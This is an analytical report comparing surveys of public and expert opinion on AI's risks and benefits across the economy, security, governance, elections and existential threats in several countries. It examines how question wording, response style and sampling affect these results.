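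People can expect both great benefit and great harm without feeling torn. Bao distinguishes two ways of measuring ambivalence: comparing separate ratings of good and bad, or asking people whether they feel torn. The five classes come from the first method, so they don't show whether people in the ambivalent class feel torn. Some may think that AI, like other powerful technologies, will have large effects of every kind. Others may expect the gains and losses to fall on different people. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, a survey about generative AI, respondents generally expected companies to profit, but few expected higher wages or more hiring. Someone with those expectations can consistently agree that AI will strengthen the economy and displace workers.

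### Views, or the lack of them?

The answers of ambiguous and indifferent people are harder to interpret. Bao defines indifference as rating the good and the bad equally low. But a person who answers "unlikely" to everything may have concluded that AI is overrated, or may never have thought about it. Consistently middle answers can likewise reflect a balanced view or, as with the midpoint of Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's scale, no opinion.

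In 2020, only 13 per cent of respondents felt mostly or very informed about AI's impact on society, while 51 per cent felt mostly uninformed or not informed at all. A third chose "neither/nor" when asked whether they supported the use of AI, and 42 per cent did so when asked whether AI is morally acceptable. Americans were still unsure about AI after chatbots arrived, and were divided over the morality of creating it (University of Wisconsin-Madison, 2026).

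The answer options may have hidden some respondents' lack of a view on the ten outcomes. The factual questions in the 2020 survey included a "don't know" option, which 24 to 42 per cent chose, depending on the question. The published answers on the ten outcomes have no such category, and the seven likelihood ratings add up to 100 per cent. People usually need less knowledge to guess at the future than to answer a factual question, so fewer people may have lacked a view on the outcomes, though surely some did.

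Still, ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because similar classes appeared among the AI researchers. Nine per cent of them leaned towards ambiguous answers and 6 per cent towards indifferent ones, almost the same shares as in the public. They had published work on AI, so they can hardly have lacked the information to form an opinion. They distinguished more between outcomes than laypeople in the corresponding classes, though. The indifferent researchers, for instance, thought moderate job losses and some gains for health and the economy were plausible, but doubted most of the other risks. The public's answers varied less between outcomes and seem more like those of people with no particular view, though they could also reflect a general belief that AI won't change much.

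The problem extends beyond these two classes, which make up 14 per cent of the sample. Since 51 per cent of respondents felt uninformed about AI's impact on society, at least 37 per cent of the sample must have felt uninformed and been in the negative, ambivalent or tepid class. People can worry about AI without knowing much about it, and strong answers aren't necessarily better founded than weak ones. A "don't know" option would help to separate people without a view from people who expect little, as would asking the same respondents again some months later to see whether their answers had changed.

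## In which domain does perceived risk most exceed perceived benefit?

In Germany in February 2025, perceived risk exceeded perceived benefit most for existential threats, with state capacity a very close second. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,850 adults there about five domains.

The table shows the statements, their mean answers on a scale from 1 to 7, and the risk-benefit gap (risk minus benefit). The statements are in slightly simplified English but keep each "will", "can" and "could".

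| Domain | Benefit statement | Mean | Risk statement | Mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI will drive significant economic expansion in this country | 3.87 | AI is likely to cause widespread job losses and unemployment | 4.16 | 0.29 |
| International security | AI will give our military advanced defence capabilities, ensuring national security | 3.88 | Military AI can lead to unintended escalation or conflict, for lack of human judgement | 4.47 | 0.59 |
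| State capacity | AI will help governments plan for the future and manage crises more efficiently | 3.67 | As AI takes over more decision-making, we risk losing control over our lives | 4.78 | 1.11 |
| Elections | AI helps parties communicate more successfully with voters | 3.62 | AI will allow parties to manipulate voters more successfully | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| Existential threats | AI will help humanity address existential threats more successfully | 3.76 | Unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity | 4.91 | 1.15 |

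Perceived risk exceeds perceived benefit in all five domains, with every mean benefit rating below the scale's midpoint of 4 and every mean risk rating above it. But the standard deviations are between 1.6 and 1.8, so answers covered most of the scale, and many Germans must have expected growth or better crisis management.

Mean perceived benefit varies by only 0.26 points across the domains, from elections (lowest) to defence (highest), while mean perceived risk varies by 0.75 points. The gap between risk and benefit therefore depends mostly on perceived risk, and ranking the domains by risk alone gives the same order as ranking them by gap.

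Some of the differences between gaps are too small to trust. A rough calculation from the published standard deviations, treating the quota sample as random, gives a margin of error of about 0.1 for the difference between two gaps. The gap for existential threats is 0.04 larger than the gap for state capacity, which could easily be chance. It is 0.16 larger than the gap for elections, which probably isn't chance, and the gaps for security and the economy are clearly lower still.

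### Why did Americans agree more with everything?

Jungherr and colleagues had asked 1,199 Americans about six of the statements in April 2024, ten months earlier. The nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues in early 2026 repeated four of the six in both countries, leaving out the two about the military.

| Statement | US, April 2024 | Germany, Feb. 2025 | US, early 2026 | Germany, early 2026 |
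|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | 4.48 | 3.87 | 4.68 | 4.44 |
| Job losses | 5.12 | 4.16 | 5.23 | 4.49 |
| Better defence | 4.71 | 3.88 | – | – |
| Unintended escalation | 5.24 | 4.47 | – | – |
| Government planning | 4.34 | 3.67 | 4.45 | 4.06 |
| Unchecked AI as a threat to humanity | 5.47 | 4.91 | 5.59 | 5.03 |

In the two earlier surveys, Americans agreed more than Germans with all six statements, by an average of 0.70 points for the three benefits and 0.76 for the three risks. This suggests a difference in response style, the habit of choosing high or low answers whatever the question. If Americans were simply more optimistic about AI, they should have agreed more with the benefits and less with the risks.

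The risk-benefit gap partly corrects for a habit of agreeing with statements. If the habit adds half a point to both answers, subtracting one from the other cancels it out. The American gap for security was 0.53, close to the German 0.59, although Americans agreed much more with both statements. For the economy, the American gap was 0.64, more than twice the German one, because Americans agreed much more that AI would eliminate jobs. The American survey didn't include both a risk and a benefit statement for any other domain.

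Americans may also really expect AI to change more, for better and for worse. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, asked 1,800 Germans and 1,756 Americans what developers should aim for when adjusting AI output: accuracy, safety, less bias, or a picture of the world as it should be. The Americans used AI more and supported all four aims more strongly. The researchers attribute this to greater openness to technology and more involvement with AI. But a habit of agreeing with survey questions would produce the same result, so this comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

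The 2026 survey is more helpful because the same company asked people in both countries the same questions in the same weeks. The American lead on growth shrank from 0.61 to 0.24 points, and on government planning from 0.67 to 0.39. On the two election statements, which Americans had not rated in 2024, the lead was only 0.11 and 0.05. It remained large for job losses (0.74) and the threat to humanity (0.56), two statements worded more strongly in German than in English. A general habit of agreeing should raise all the ratings by similar amounts, so it probably explains only a small part of the difference.

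Most of the change between the earlier and later surveys was in the German answers. American answers to the four repeated statements rose by between 0.11 and 0.20 points in almost two years, while German agreement with the statement about growth rose by 0.57 points in one year. Germans could choose "cannot assess" in 2026, whereas every respondent in 2025 rated every statement, but this can't be the main reason for the rise. Even if each of the 142 Germans who did not rate growth in 2026 had picked 1, the mean would have been 3.95, still no lower than in 2025. Other possible reasons are that the rest of the questionnaire was different, that the 2026 sample represents only internet users, and that views may have changed.

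Average scores can also differ a lot between samples from the same country. In June 2024, Americans recruited through Prolific, a platform where people take part in paid studies, averaged 4.41 on the statement about losing control over our lives, while the American respondents in early 2026 averaged 5.27.

### Does the order hold in other countries?

For the nine-country survey, the polling company Ipsos questioned 1,000 people in each country between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Respondents came from its online panel and earned points for taking part. Ipsos set quotas for gender, age and region and monitored education so that each sample would resemble the country's adult internet users. It removed 1,388 people who rushed through the questionnaire or gave the same answer to whole blocks of questions, and another 241 who failed attention checks.

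Each cell below gives the benefit mean, the risk mean and, in brackets, the gap.

| Country | Economy | State capacity | Elections | Existential threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 4.29 / 5.47 (1.18) | 4.12 / 5.31 (1.19) | 4.24 / 5.33 (1.09) | 4.12 / 5.65 (1.53) |
| UK | 4.51 / 5.36 (0.85) | 4.42 / 5.34 (0.92) | 4.07 / 5.28 (1.21) | 4.24 / 5.60 (1.36) |
| Finland | 4.22 / 4.94 (0.72) | 4.08 / 4.74 (0.66) | 3.93 / 5.08 (1.15) | 4.13 / 5.54 (1.41) |
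| US | 4.68 / 5.23 (0.55) | 4.45 / 5.27 (0.82) | 4.25 / 5.16 (0.91) | 4.44 / 5.59 (1.15) |
| Germany | 4.44 / 4.49 (0.05) | 4.06 / 5.05 (0.99) | 4.14 / 5.11 (0.97) | 4.15 / 5.03 (0.88) |
| Spain | 4.76 / 5.34 (0.58) | 4.67 / 5.19 (0.52) | 4.46 / 5.24 (0.78) | 4.73 / 5.40 (0.67) |
| Italy | 4.45 / 5.10 (0.65) | 4.43 / 5.12 (0.69) | 4.15 / 4.91 (0.76) | 4.50 / 4.85 (0.35) |
| Taiwan | 5.23 / 5.29 (0.06) | 5.05 / 5.11 (0.06) | 4.64 / 4.81 (0.17) | 5.03 / 5.33 (0.30) |
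| China | 5.36 / 4.67 (−0.69) | 5.39 / 4.20 (−1.19) | 5.04 / 4.55 (−0.49) | 5.14 / 4.89 (−0.25) |

Perceived risk exceeds perceived benefit most for existential threats in France, the UK, Finland, the US and Taiwan. The gap is largest for elections in Italy and Spain, and narrowly largest for state capacity in Germany. With roughly 850 answers to each statement, two gaps that differ by less than about 0.15 may differ only by chance, so no domain clearly leads in Germany, Spain or Italy. With all nine countries weighted equally, the average gap is 0.82 for existential threats, 0.73 for elections, 0.52 for state capacity and 0.44 for the economy.

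China is the only country where people expected more benefit than risk, and they did so in all four domains. The balance was most favourable for state capacity, the domain where risk exceeded benefit by the most in Germany. Even in China, though, the balance was least favourable for existential threats. Some Chinese respondents may have been guarded when a pollster asked about their government, and statements about parties and voters don't fit a one-party state well.

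The pattern in the first German survey, where risk ratings varied across domains much more than benefit ratings, does not hold in every country. It does in Finland, where mean risk ratings span 0.80 points and mean benefit ratings span 0.29. In the UK, Italy, Spain and Taiwan, however, benefit ratings vary slightly more than risk ratings. In seven of the nine countries, the least popular benefit was AI's help for parties in communicating with voters. Elections therefore rank high for risk relative to benefit partly because people see little good in AI there, not only because they fear manipulation.

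People also left benefit statements unrated more often than risk statements. In France, 246 of the 1,000 respondents did not rate the statement on growth, while 98 did not rate the one on job losses. On the survey's military questions, which also offered "cannot assess", people who gave no rating at all tended to expect less benefit from AI. If people who skipped the benefit statements also expected less benefit, the published benefit means are a little too high and the real gaps between risk and benefit are somewhat larger.

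Comparisons of perceived risk and benefit between countries may be unreliable. Jungherr and colleagues tested whether people in the nine countries used the scale for the military questions in the same way, and concluded that comparisons of country means are only approximate. They report no such test for the statements on AI's benefits and risks. The order of the domains within a country doesn't depend on comparisons between countries.

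### How much of an answer is about the domain?

The gaps tell us how domains differ on average. They don't tell us whether a person who worries about AI in elections is thinking about elections, or worries about AI everywhere. Cronbach's alpha, the measure of how closely the answers in a battery rise and fall together, contains a clue. It depends on the number of statements, k, and the average correlation between them, r̄. A correlation of 0 means that knowing how a person answered one statement doesn't help to predict their answer to another, and a correlation of 1 means that it predicts the other perfectly. If answers to all the statements vary by about the same amount,

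α = k r̄ ÷ (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

Because k is in the formula, a long battery can have a high alpha even if its statements are only loosely related. To remove the effect of length, we can solve for the average correlation:

r̄ = α ÷ (k − (k − 1) α)

In the 2025 German survey, alpha was 0.87 for the five benefits, which implies an average correlation between them of 0.87 ÷ (5 − 4 × 0.87) = 0.57. For the five risks, alpha was 0.83, which implies an average correlation of 0.83 ÷ (5 − 4 × 0.83) = 0.49. The standard deviations that Jungherr and Rauchfleisch report for the averaged scores imply almost exactly the same correlations.

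These correlations are high for statements about topics as different as economic growth and election campaigns. Suppose each answer is the sum of a general view, which a person brings to all five statements, and something specific to that statement. If the general view counts equally in all five, the share of the differences between people that it explains equals the average correlation, which would be 57 per cent for a typical benefit answer and 49 per cent for a typical risk answer. The rest includes real opinions about the domain, unusual readings of the statement and careless answers.

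The domain explains only about 2 per cent of the variation in answers to the five risk statements, and less than half a per cent of the variation in answers about benefits. A German's answer to one of these statements would be much better predicted by their answer to another than by the domain it was about.

The differences between domains can be real even though the answers are correlated. If every German rated the threat to humanity exactly half a point higher than job losses, the two answers would correlate perfectly, but their means would still differ by half a point. Correlation measures whether people who give higher answers to one question also give higher answers to the other, regardless of how high the answers are on average.

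The shared part of the answers could also reflect a habit of agreeing and have little to do with AI, but some evidence points against this. The researchers built the battery for an experiment on citizens' discussions, in which people with high benefit scores were less put off by AI moderators and people with high risk scores were more put off. If both scores mainly measured a habit of agreeing, they should have had similar effects.

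The later survey confirms that people's answers about different benefits are correlated, as are their answers about different risks. Across the nine countries, Cronbach's alpha was 0.86 for four benefits and 0.78 for four risks, which implies average correlations of 0.61 and 0.47. Alpha was higher for benefits in every country except China. People's hopes for AI seem to be closer to a single attitude than their fears are. This may be because someone who thinks the technology works well expects it to help almost anywhere, whereas losing a job and being misled by a political party are separate harms.

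### Are the pairs a fair comparison?

In the English version of the two statements about existential threats, the risk statement uses "could", which is softer than the "will" in the benefit statement. This might explain why existential threats have the largest gap between perceived risk and perceived benefit in so many countries. The 2026 translations allow a rough test of this explanation.

The original German questionnaire uses "wird" (will) in both statements. German respondents rated the claim that uncontrolled AI development *will* be an existential threat. They also read that AI *will* destroy many jobs and lead to high unemployment, which the English version only calls likely. Ipsos translated the other countries' versions from an English text, and these use the softer wording for the threat to humanity.

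Germans answered much like people elsewhere on the two risk statements that are equally strong in German and English. They scored 0.10 points below the average of the other countries, excluding China, on losing control over our lives, and the same as that average on the manipulation of voters. But they scored 0.39 points lower on the threat to humanity and 0.76 lower on job losses, the two statements with stronger wording in German. Germans may have their own reasons to worry less about these two risks, so the verbs may not explain the whole difference. But if the softer wording raised scores on the threat to humanity by about 0.4 points elsewhere, correcting for it would move existential threats out of first place in all five countries where they hold it. Elections would replace them in the UK, Finland, the US and Taiwan, and state capacity would narrowly do so in France.

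The implications for the first German survey are less clear, because Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also asked those questions in German and the "could" in their paper is a translation. If the German wording was the same as in 2026, existential threats came first in February 2025 even though the statement used "will" rather than "could", and the small gap for the economy is partly due to an unusually strong statement about jobs.

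The word "unchecked" is a problem in every language because it adds a condition. People who are confident that governments will keep AI under control can still agree that unchecked development would be dangerous. The benefit statement has no such condition. A closer match would be that AI, if carefully controlled, could help humanity survive, and more people would probably agree with that than with the present version. The wording may also partly explain why the threat to humanity scored well above job losses in Germany in 2025, whereas Zhang and Dafoe's respondents rated critical AI failures as less likely than unemployment.

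Soft wording can't explain the whole order, however. The statement on military escalation should be easy to agree with, because it is worded only as AI "can" lead to conflict and includes a reason, yet it had the second-lowest risk mean in Germany in 2025. The matching benefit statement should be harder to agree with, since it combines two claims, advanced capabilities and national security. If wording were all that mattered, security would have had a large gap between risk and benefit, but its gap was the second smallest.

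For state capacity, only the benefit statement mentions governments. The risk statement doesn't specify whose decisions AI would take over, so respondents could be thinking of a welfare office, an employer, a bank or a phone. They could welcome AI in disaster planning and still dread it in all these other settings. The German gap of 1.11 is therefore between a fairly narrow benefit and a very broad risk, and it doesn't show that Germans expect AI to make their government worse. Neither survey included a matching risk, such as AI leading governments into bad decisions in a crisis.

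The election statements, the best-matched pair, still produced a gap of 0.99 in Germany in 2025. A year later, elections had the largest or second-largest gap in every country except France. "Manipulate" is a loaded word, and better communication with voters mainly benefits parties, so people who dislike parties may not count it as a benefit. Even so, of the three large German gaps, the election gap is the least likely to result from mismatched statements.

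## Do other surveys rank the domains in the same order?

The order is only partly the same in other surveys. They support the finding that people see a better balance of benefit and risk in the economy than in elections, but the rank of existential threats depends heavily on what researchers ask. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch based their order on two sentences per domain, so studies with longer lists of topics are a useful check.

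### Seventy-one statements about AI in ten years

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,100 Germans from an online panel about what AI might do or become within ten years. Each respondent rated a random 15 of 71 short statements on how likely each was to come true, how risky that would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative it would be overall. The researchers converted the average ratings from six-point scales to a range from −100 to +100, with 0 as neutral. About 230 people rated each statement, so the averages have a margin of error of roughly 7 points either way.

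The table shows statements that come close to the five domains. The matches are rough, and none of the 71 statements is about elections.

| Closest domain | "In 10 years, AI..." | Likelihood | Risk | Benefit | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | promotes innovation | 46 | 12 | 32 | 16 |
| Economy | creates many jobs | −31 | 29 | 2 | −5 |
| Economy | destroys many jobs | 46 | 49 | −14 | −34 |
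| International security | improves the security of people | 18 | 13 | 25 | 12 |
| International security | determines warfare | 24 | 66 | −23 | −51 |
| State capacity | contributes to solving complex social problems | 6 | 28 | 12 | 2 |
| State capacity | makes political decisions | −17 | 63 | −31 | −50 |
| State capacity | administers justice in legal matters | −29 | 65 | −26 | −43 |
| Elections, loosely | controls what messages we receive | 52 | 56 | −18 | −41 |
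| Existential threats | can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | 57 | −24 | −46 |
| Existential threats | destroys humanity | −20 | 42 | −29 | −43 |

A domain's rank depends a good deal on which statement represents it. The risk ratings of the two security statements differ by 53 points, about a quarter of the scale. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's five mean risk ratings span only an eighth of their scale.

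People tended to be most negative about AI that takes decisions away from humans. They rated AI that makes medical diagnoses positively overall (16), but AI that decides on medical treatments negatively (−15). Asked what AI governance should focus on, 45 per cent chose human control and supervision. The next most common answer, transparency, got 13 per cent.

The wording of the statements may explain why security does so much worse here than in Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's survey, where it had the second-smallest gap. Their benefit statement is about better defences for the armed forces, whereas AI that "determines warfare" sounds as if it has taken over command from people.

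### Is the end of humanity less risky than AI in politics?

The two German surveys differ most clearly on AI's threat to human survival. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's respondents agreed more that AI threatens humanity than that it poses any other risk. Brauner and colleagues' respondents gave AI destroying humanity a risk rating of 42, about 20 points below AI making political decisions and not clearly different from AI destroying many jobs. Taken literally, the lower rating makes little sense, since destroying humanity would be worse than governing it badly.

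Respondents may have given the destruction of humanity a lower risk rating because they thought it unlikely, but that explains at most part of the rating. They thought AI making political decisions was about as unlikely, and AI administering justice no more likely, yet they rated both above 60 for risk. Across all 71 statements, the correlation between likelihood and risk was only 0.15, which could be due to chance.

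The difference between the statements probably matters more. The five-domain questions cover only unchecked AI, whereas Brauner and colleagues' statement is an unconditional prediction that AI will destroy humanity. Their respondents were more worried about AI escaping human control, which they thought fairly likely and gave a risk rating of 57.

Some respondents also seem to have rated AI in general, or how silly a statement sounded, rather than the event itself. On average, respondents considered AI that creates many jobs somewhat risky and hardly useful. They rated AI destroying humanity as more useful (−29) than AI making valuable works of art (−38). Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures quick reactions rather than thorough assessments, so the 42 is probably not a considered view of extinction.

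### Correlations across topics and across people

Brauner and colleagues found that perceived risk tends to fall as perceived benefit rises. The correlation was −0.52 across the 71 statements, using each statement's average risk and average benefit, and −0.64 across the 1,100 respondents, using each respondent's averages over 15 statements.

These figures measure different things. In this invented example, three people rate the risk and benefit of three uses of AI from 1 to 6. Each cell gives the risk rating first, then the benefit rating.

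| | Medical diagnosis | Writing news | Warfare | Person's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 3 / 5 | 4 / 4 | 5 / 3 | 4 / 4 |
| Emil | 2 / 4 | 3 / 3 | 4 / 2 | 3 / 3 |
| Fay | 1 / 3 | 2 / 2 | 3 / 1 | 2 / 2 |
| Topic's average | 2 / 4 | 3 / 3 | 4 / 2 | |

The bottom row shows that the riskier uses seem less useful to these people, so the correlation across topics is −1. The last column shows that Dora expects more risk and more benefit than Emil, and Fay expects less of both, so the correlation across people is +1. Someone who saw only the bottom row might conclude that worried people see little good in AI, which would be wrong for these three.

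The correlation across topics also depends on which topics researchers choose. They have little reason to ask about uses of AI that are both harmless and useless. If they leave those out, the remaining low-risk topics will tend to be useful, and an inverse relationship between risk and benefit can appear even if none exists among all possible topics. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, and Brauner and colleagues mention it as a possible problem with their list.

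The correlation of −0.64 across people is compatible with Bao and colleagues' finding that more than a quarter of Americans expected both great benefit and great harm, because the two surveys asked different kinds of questions. Bao and colleagues asked about separate outcomes, such as a stronger economy and lost jobs, and it is easy to expect both. Brauner and colleagues asked how risky and how useful the same event would be. Few people would call AI that criminals misuse both very risky and very useful, so asking about a single event makes opposite ratings more likely. This format is also closer to the situation described by the affect heuristic, in which a good or bad feeling about something influences judgements of both its risk and its usefulness.

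Brauner and colleagues also tested whether risk or benefit mattered more to people's overall rating of AI's value. When they compared topics, risk and benefit together explained 96 per cent of the differences in overall value, and benefit had the larger weight (0.71 against −0.50). When they compared respondents, benefit had about twice the weight of risk (0.70 against −0.36). Benefit's larger weight may partly reflect the wording of the scales, because respondents could easily treat "useful" and "positive" as the same question. If benefit does count for more, the risk-benefit gap makes opinion of AI in elections look more favourable than it is, because the gap weights risk and benefit equally and people in most countries saw the least benefit in elections.

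### Do AI experts put the topics in a different order?

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* compares the same 1,100 Germans with 119 academic AI experts, 77 of them from Germany. The researchers recruited the experts through their own networks and lists of authors and conference speakers. Only about 25 experts rated each statement, so the experts' average for a single statement could be off by as much as 25 points.

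Across all the statements, the experts saw less risk than the public (19 versus 35) and more benefit (15 versus −5). But the two groups' ratings of overall value put the statements in a similar order (a correlation of 0.86). Both thought it very risky for AI to determine warfare, for example.

Some of the largest disagreements were about economic benefits. The experts rated the benefit of AI creating many jobs at 60, and the public rated it at 2. Both groups expected AI to destroy many jobs and rated the personal risk of this about equally (46 and 49). But the public considered these job losses clearly bad overall, while the experts were neutral (3). Perhaps the experts were thinking of jobs that nobody would miss, or didn't expect to lose their own.

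How experts compare with the public depends on how researchers calculate the correlation between risk and benefit. Across topics, the correlation was almost the same for experts (−0.53) as for the public, but across people it was much weaker for experts (−0.30) than for the public (−0.64). Experts tended to rate riskier developments as less useful, but those who saw more risk than their colleagues did not necessarily see much less benefit.

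### Likelihood and impact

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 400 registered voters in the United States and 120 AI experts. It covered 18 scenarios for the next decade or two, including mass disruption of the labour market, a war between the United States and China following an AI arms race, and human extinction. To avoid mixing up likelihood and severity, respondents rated each scenario on two sliders, one from 0 to 100 per cent for its likelihood and the other from "negligible" to "catastrophic" for its impact on society.

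Three of the scenarios were existential: AI taking over the world's governments and imposing an intolerable regime, the collapse of civilisation, and extinction. Both voters and experts thought these much less likely than the other scenarios but more damaging. Existential threats can therefore rank near the bottom for likelihood and near the top for impact in the same survey. The impact rating for extinction is not very informative, though, because hardly anything could affect society more.

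Voters rated the scenarios as more likely and more damaging than the experts did. Their answers about different dangers were also more closely related than the experts' answers were. For instance, voters who thought a global financial meltdown likely also tended to think a catastrophe such as the collapse of civilisation likely. This suggests that a general view of AI influences laypeople's answers more than it does experts'.

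The sample of experts is weak. The researchers emailed 8,000 people who had published machine-learning papers and offered each a $50 gift card, but only 120 took part. The survey also can't rank all five domains, because elections appear only as an example in a scenario about information warfare and no scenario is about how well governments work. All 18 scenarios describe harms, not benefits.

### The economy and elections in the United States

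*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) draws on a stronger sample of the public. In August 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults from a panel recruited by randomly sampling home addresses. Between August and October, it also surveyed 1,013 experts who had written papers for or spoken at at least one of 21 AI conferences. The expert results describe only the people surveyed, because nobody has reliable figures on the whole profession that could be used to weight their answers.

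Both groups judged whether AI would have a positive or negative effect on ten areas of American life over the next 20 years. Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years*, a chapter of the report, includes these shares who expected a very or somewhat positive effect:

| Area | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 44% | 84% |
| How people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
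| The economy | 21% | 69% |
| News | 10% | 18% |
| Elections | 9% | 11% |

Half of the public and 61 per cent of the experts expected AI to harm elections. The experts were at least as pessimistic as the public about elections, even though they were more than three times as likely as the public to expect a good effect on the economy. A general liking for AI can't explain that pattern, so the experts must have judged elections separately. The public was less sure, and 23 per cent gave no prediction about elections.

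Pew asked respondents for a single judgement of the overall balance, the format that Binder and colleagues criticised. Respondents still ranked the economy ahead of elections, as they did on the separate benefit and risk statements in the five-domain battery. The two formats have different weaknesses, so this agreement makes it less likely that the order comes only from the wording.

Pew also asked how AI would affect the number of jobs. Among the experts, 39 per cent expected fewer jobs and 19 per cent expected more, compared with 64 and 5 per cent of the public. Smaller shares, 20 per cent of the experts and 35 per cent of the public, thought AI likely to cause major harm to humans. Even these percentages probably overstate how many expected an existential catastrophe, because major harm could fall far short of extinction.

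Pew asked the public the jobs question again in June 2026, and 71 per cent now expected fewer jobs (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on another survey, from February 2026, in which four in ten Americans expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years and far fewer expected it to be good. Neither survey included experts.

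### Which rankings hold?

The most reliable result is that the economy ranks above elections. People saw a worse balance of benefits and risks for elections than for the economy in Pew's survey, in Germany in 2025, and in eight of the nine countries that Jungherr and colleagues surveyed in 2026. In France, the two were too close to separate.

The rank of existential threats depends on the question. They come first, or close to it, when researchers ask how bad a catastrophe would be or whether unchecked AI would threaten humanity, but they fall behind job losses when researchers ask what will happen, as in Zhang and Dafoe's survey. A high score on the five-domain battery therefore shows that people take the danger seriously, but not that they expect AI to destroy humanity.

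International security and state capacity could each rank higher or lower depending on whether a survey asks about AI that gives advice or AI that gives orders. Germans disliked the idea of AI determining warfare or making political decisions, but they were mildly positive about AI that improves people's security or helps to solve social problems.

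## Do people expect AI to bring growth or job losses?

More Americans expect AI to speed up economic growth than doubt it will, and a large majority expect it to lead to job losses. In most surveys, people are more positive about AI's effect on the economy than on elections, but polls about the economy often combine four questions that people answer differently: whether AI will enlarge the economy, whether it will reduce jobs overall, whether it threatens their own job, and who will receive the gains.

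### Growth and "the economy"

*Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the first results of a monthly index by the news site Axios and the polling company CivicScience, which surveyed more than 7,300 American adults online between 1 and 26 October 2026. Positive answers led negative ones by 10 percentage points on whether AI will lead to faster economic growth, the only one of the index's six topics where they were ahead. Negative answers led by 30.4 points on whether AI will create more jobs.

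Respondents probably distinguished between output and employment, which can move in opposite directions if machines do more of the work. Berkowitz instead sees this as a gap between what people think AI will do collectively and what it will do to individuals, but the number of jobs in a country is also a collective matter.

Pollsters who ask about "the economy" instead of growth get gloomier answers. In February and March 2026, the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 adults how AI would affect the economy over the next 10 years. Nineteen per cent expected a positive impact and 38 per cent a negative one, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* topline report (2026). In February, YouGov (2026) found that 16 per cent were positive and 45 per cent negative. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that in an April Fox News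 poll, 27 per cent of voters thought AI helps the national economy and 42 per cent thought it hurts.

The difference in wording probably matters more than the differences in dates and samples. A person who expects both higher output and mass layoffs can agree that AI will speed up growth and still call its effect on the economy negative. The benefit statement in the five-domain battery is about growth, so it probably makes opinion of AI's economic effect look more positive than a broader statement would.

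### Jobs in the country as a whole

In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe asked respondents whether they agreed that "automation and AI will create more jobs than they will eliminate". They adapted a statement about computers and factory automation that the US National Science Foundation had used in eight surveys between 1983 and 2003. The old statement had no time frame, so Zhang and Dafoe randomly assigned each person one of four versions, which specified no time frame, 10 years, 20 years or 50 years. About 500 people answered each.

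| Time frame | Agree | Disagree | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 49% | 24% |
| 10 years | 21% | 53% | 26% |
| 20 years | 22% | 52% | 26% |
| 50 years | 22% | 54% | 24% |

The differences between the three periods are small enough to be due to chance. Zhang and Dafoe found this puzzling, because machines should be able to take over more work as time passes. They suggest that people may expect ten years of upheaval before institutions adapt and the labour market settles. But disagreement was no lower for 50 years than for 10, so there is no sign that people expected a recovery. A simpler explanation is that each person saw only one period and couldn't compare it with the others, so many probably gave their general opinion of automation. With groups of this size, the experiment could also easily have missed a real difference of less than about six points.

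The 49 per cent who disagreed should include both people who expected a net loss of jobs and people who thought AI would create exactly as many jobs as it eliminated. Agreement was 12 points lower than in 2003, and "don't know" answers were 18 points higher. Zhang and Dafoe warn that the new wording and the switch from telephone to online interviews may have caused some of this change.

Newer questions avoid the problem by letting people answer that the number of jobs will stay about the same. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) asked whether AI will lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in the United States over the next 20 years. CBS News (2026) asked whether AI will increase, decrease or have no impact on the number of jobs available. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, covers the next 10 years. Annenberg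 asked a broader question about a positive or negative impact on "employment and jobs", which could include pay and working conditions.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Fewer jobs, or negative | More jobs, or positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Not specified | Not specified | 79% | 6% |
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June | 3,488 | 71% | 5% |
| CBS News | 13–15 May | 2,064 | 65% | 18% |
| YouGov | 13–16 February | Not specified | 63% | 7% |
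| Annenberg | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | 58% | 12% |

The 6 per cent in Gallup's row comes from Semafor's report on the survey. In every poll in the table, pessimists outnumber optimists by more than three to one. The percentages vary between polls partly because the answer options differ. Pew offered "not sure", which 14 per cent chose. The CBS results have no such category, so some respondents without a view may have guessed. The time frames probably matter less, since they made little difference in 2018.

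Young adults used to be somewhat less pessimistic than people in mid-career, but most of that difference has disappeared. McClain and Park report that in June 2026, 73 per cent of adults under 30 expected fewer jobs, up from 61 per cent two years earlier. In Gallup's survey, the share rose from 62 to 75 per cent in one year.

### One's own job

Far fewer people fear for their own job, although the figure depends heavily on the question.

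| Subject of the question | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Technology is "very" or "somewhat" likely to eliminate their job within five years | Gallup, 2026 | 18% of workers |
| Worry that technology could make their job obsolete | Gallup, August 2026 | 27% of workers |
| Worry about losing their job or some of their hours because of AI | Annenberg, February–March 2026 | 29% of adults |
| Worry that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work | Reuters/Ipsos, June 2026 | 53% of adults |

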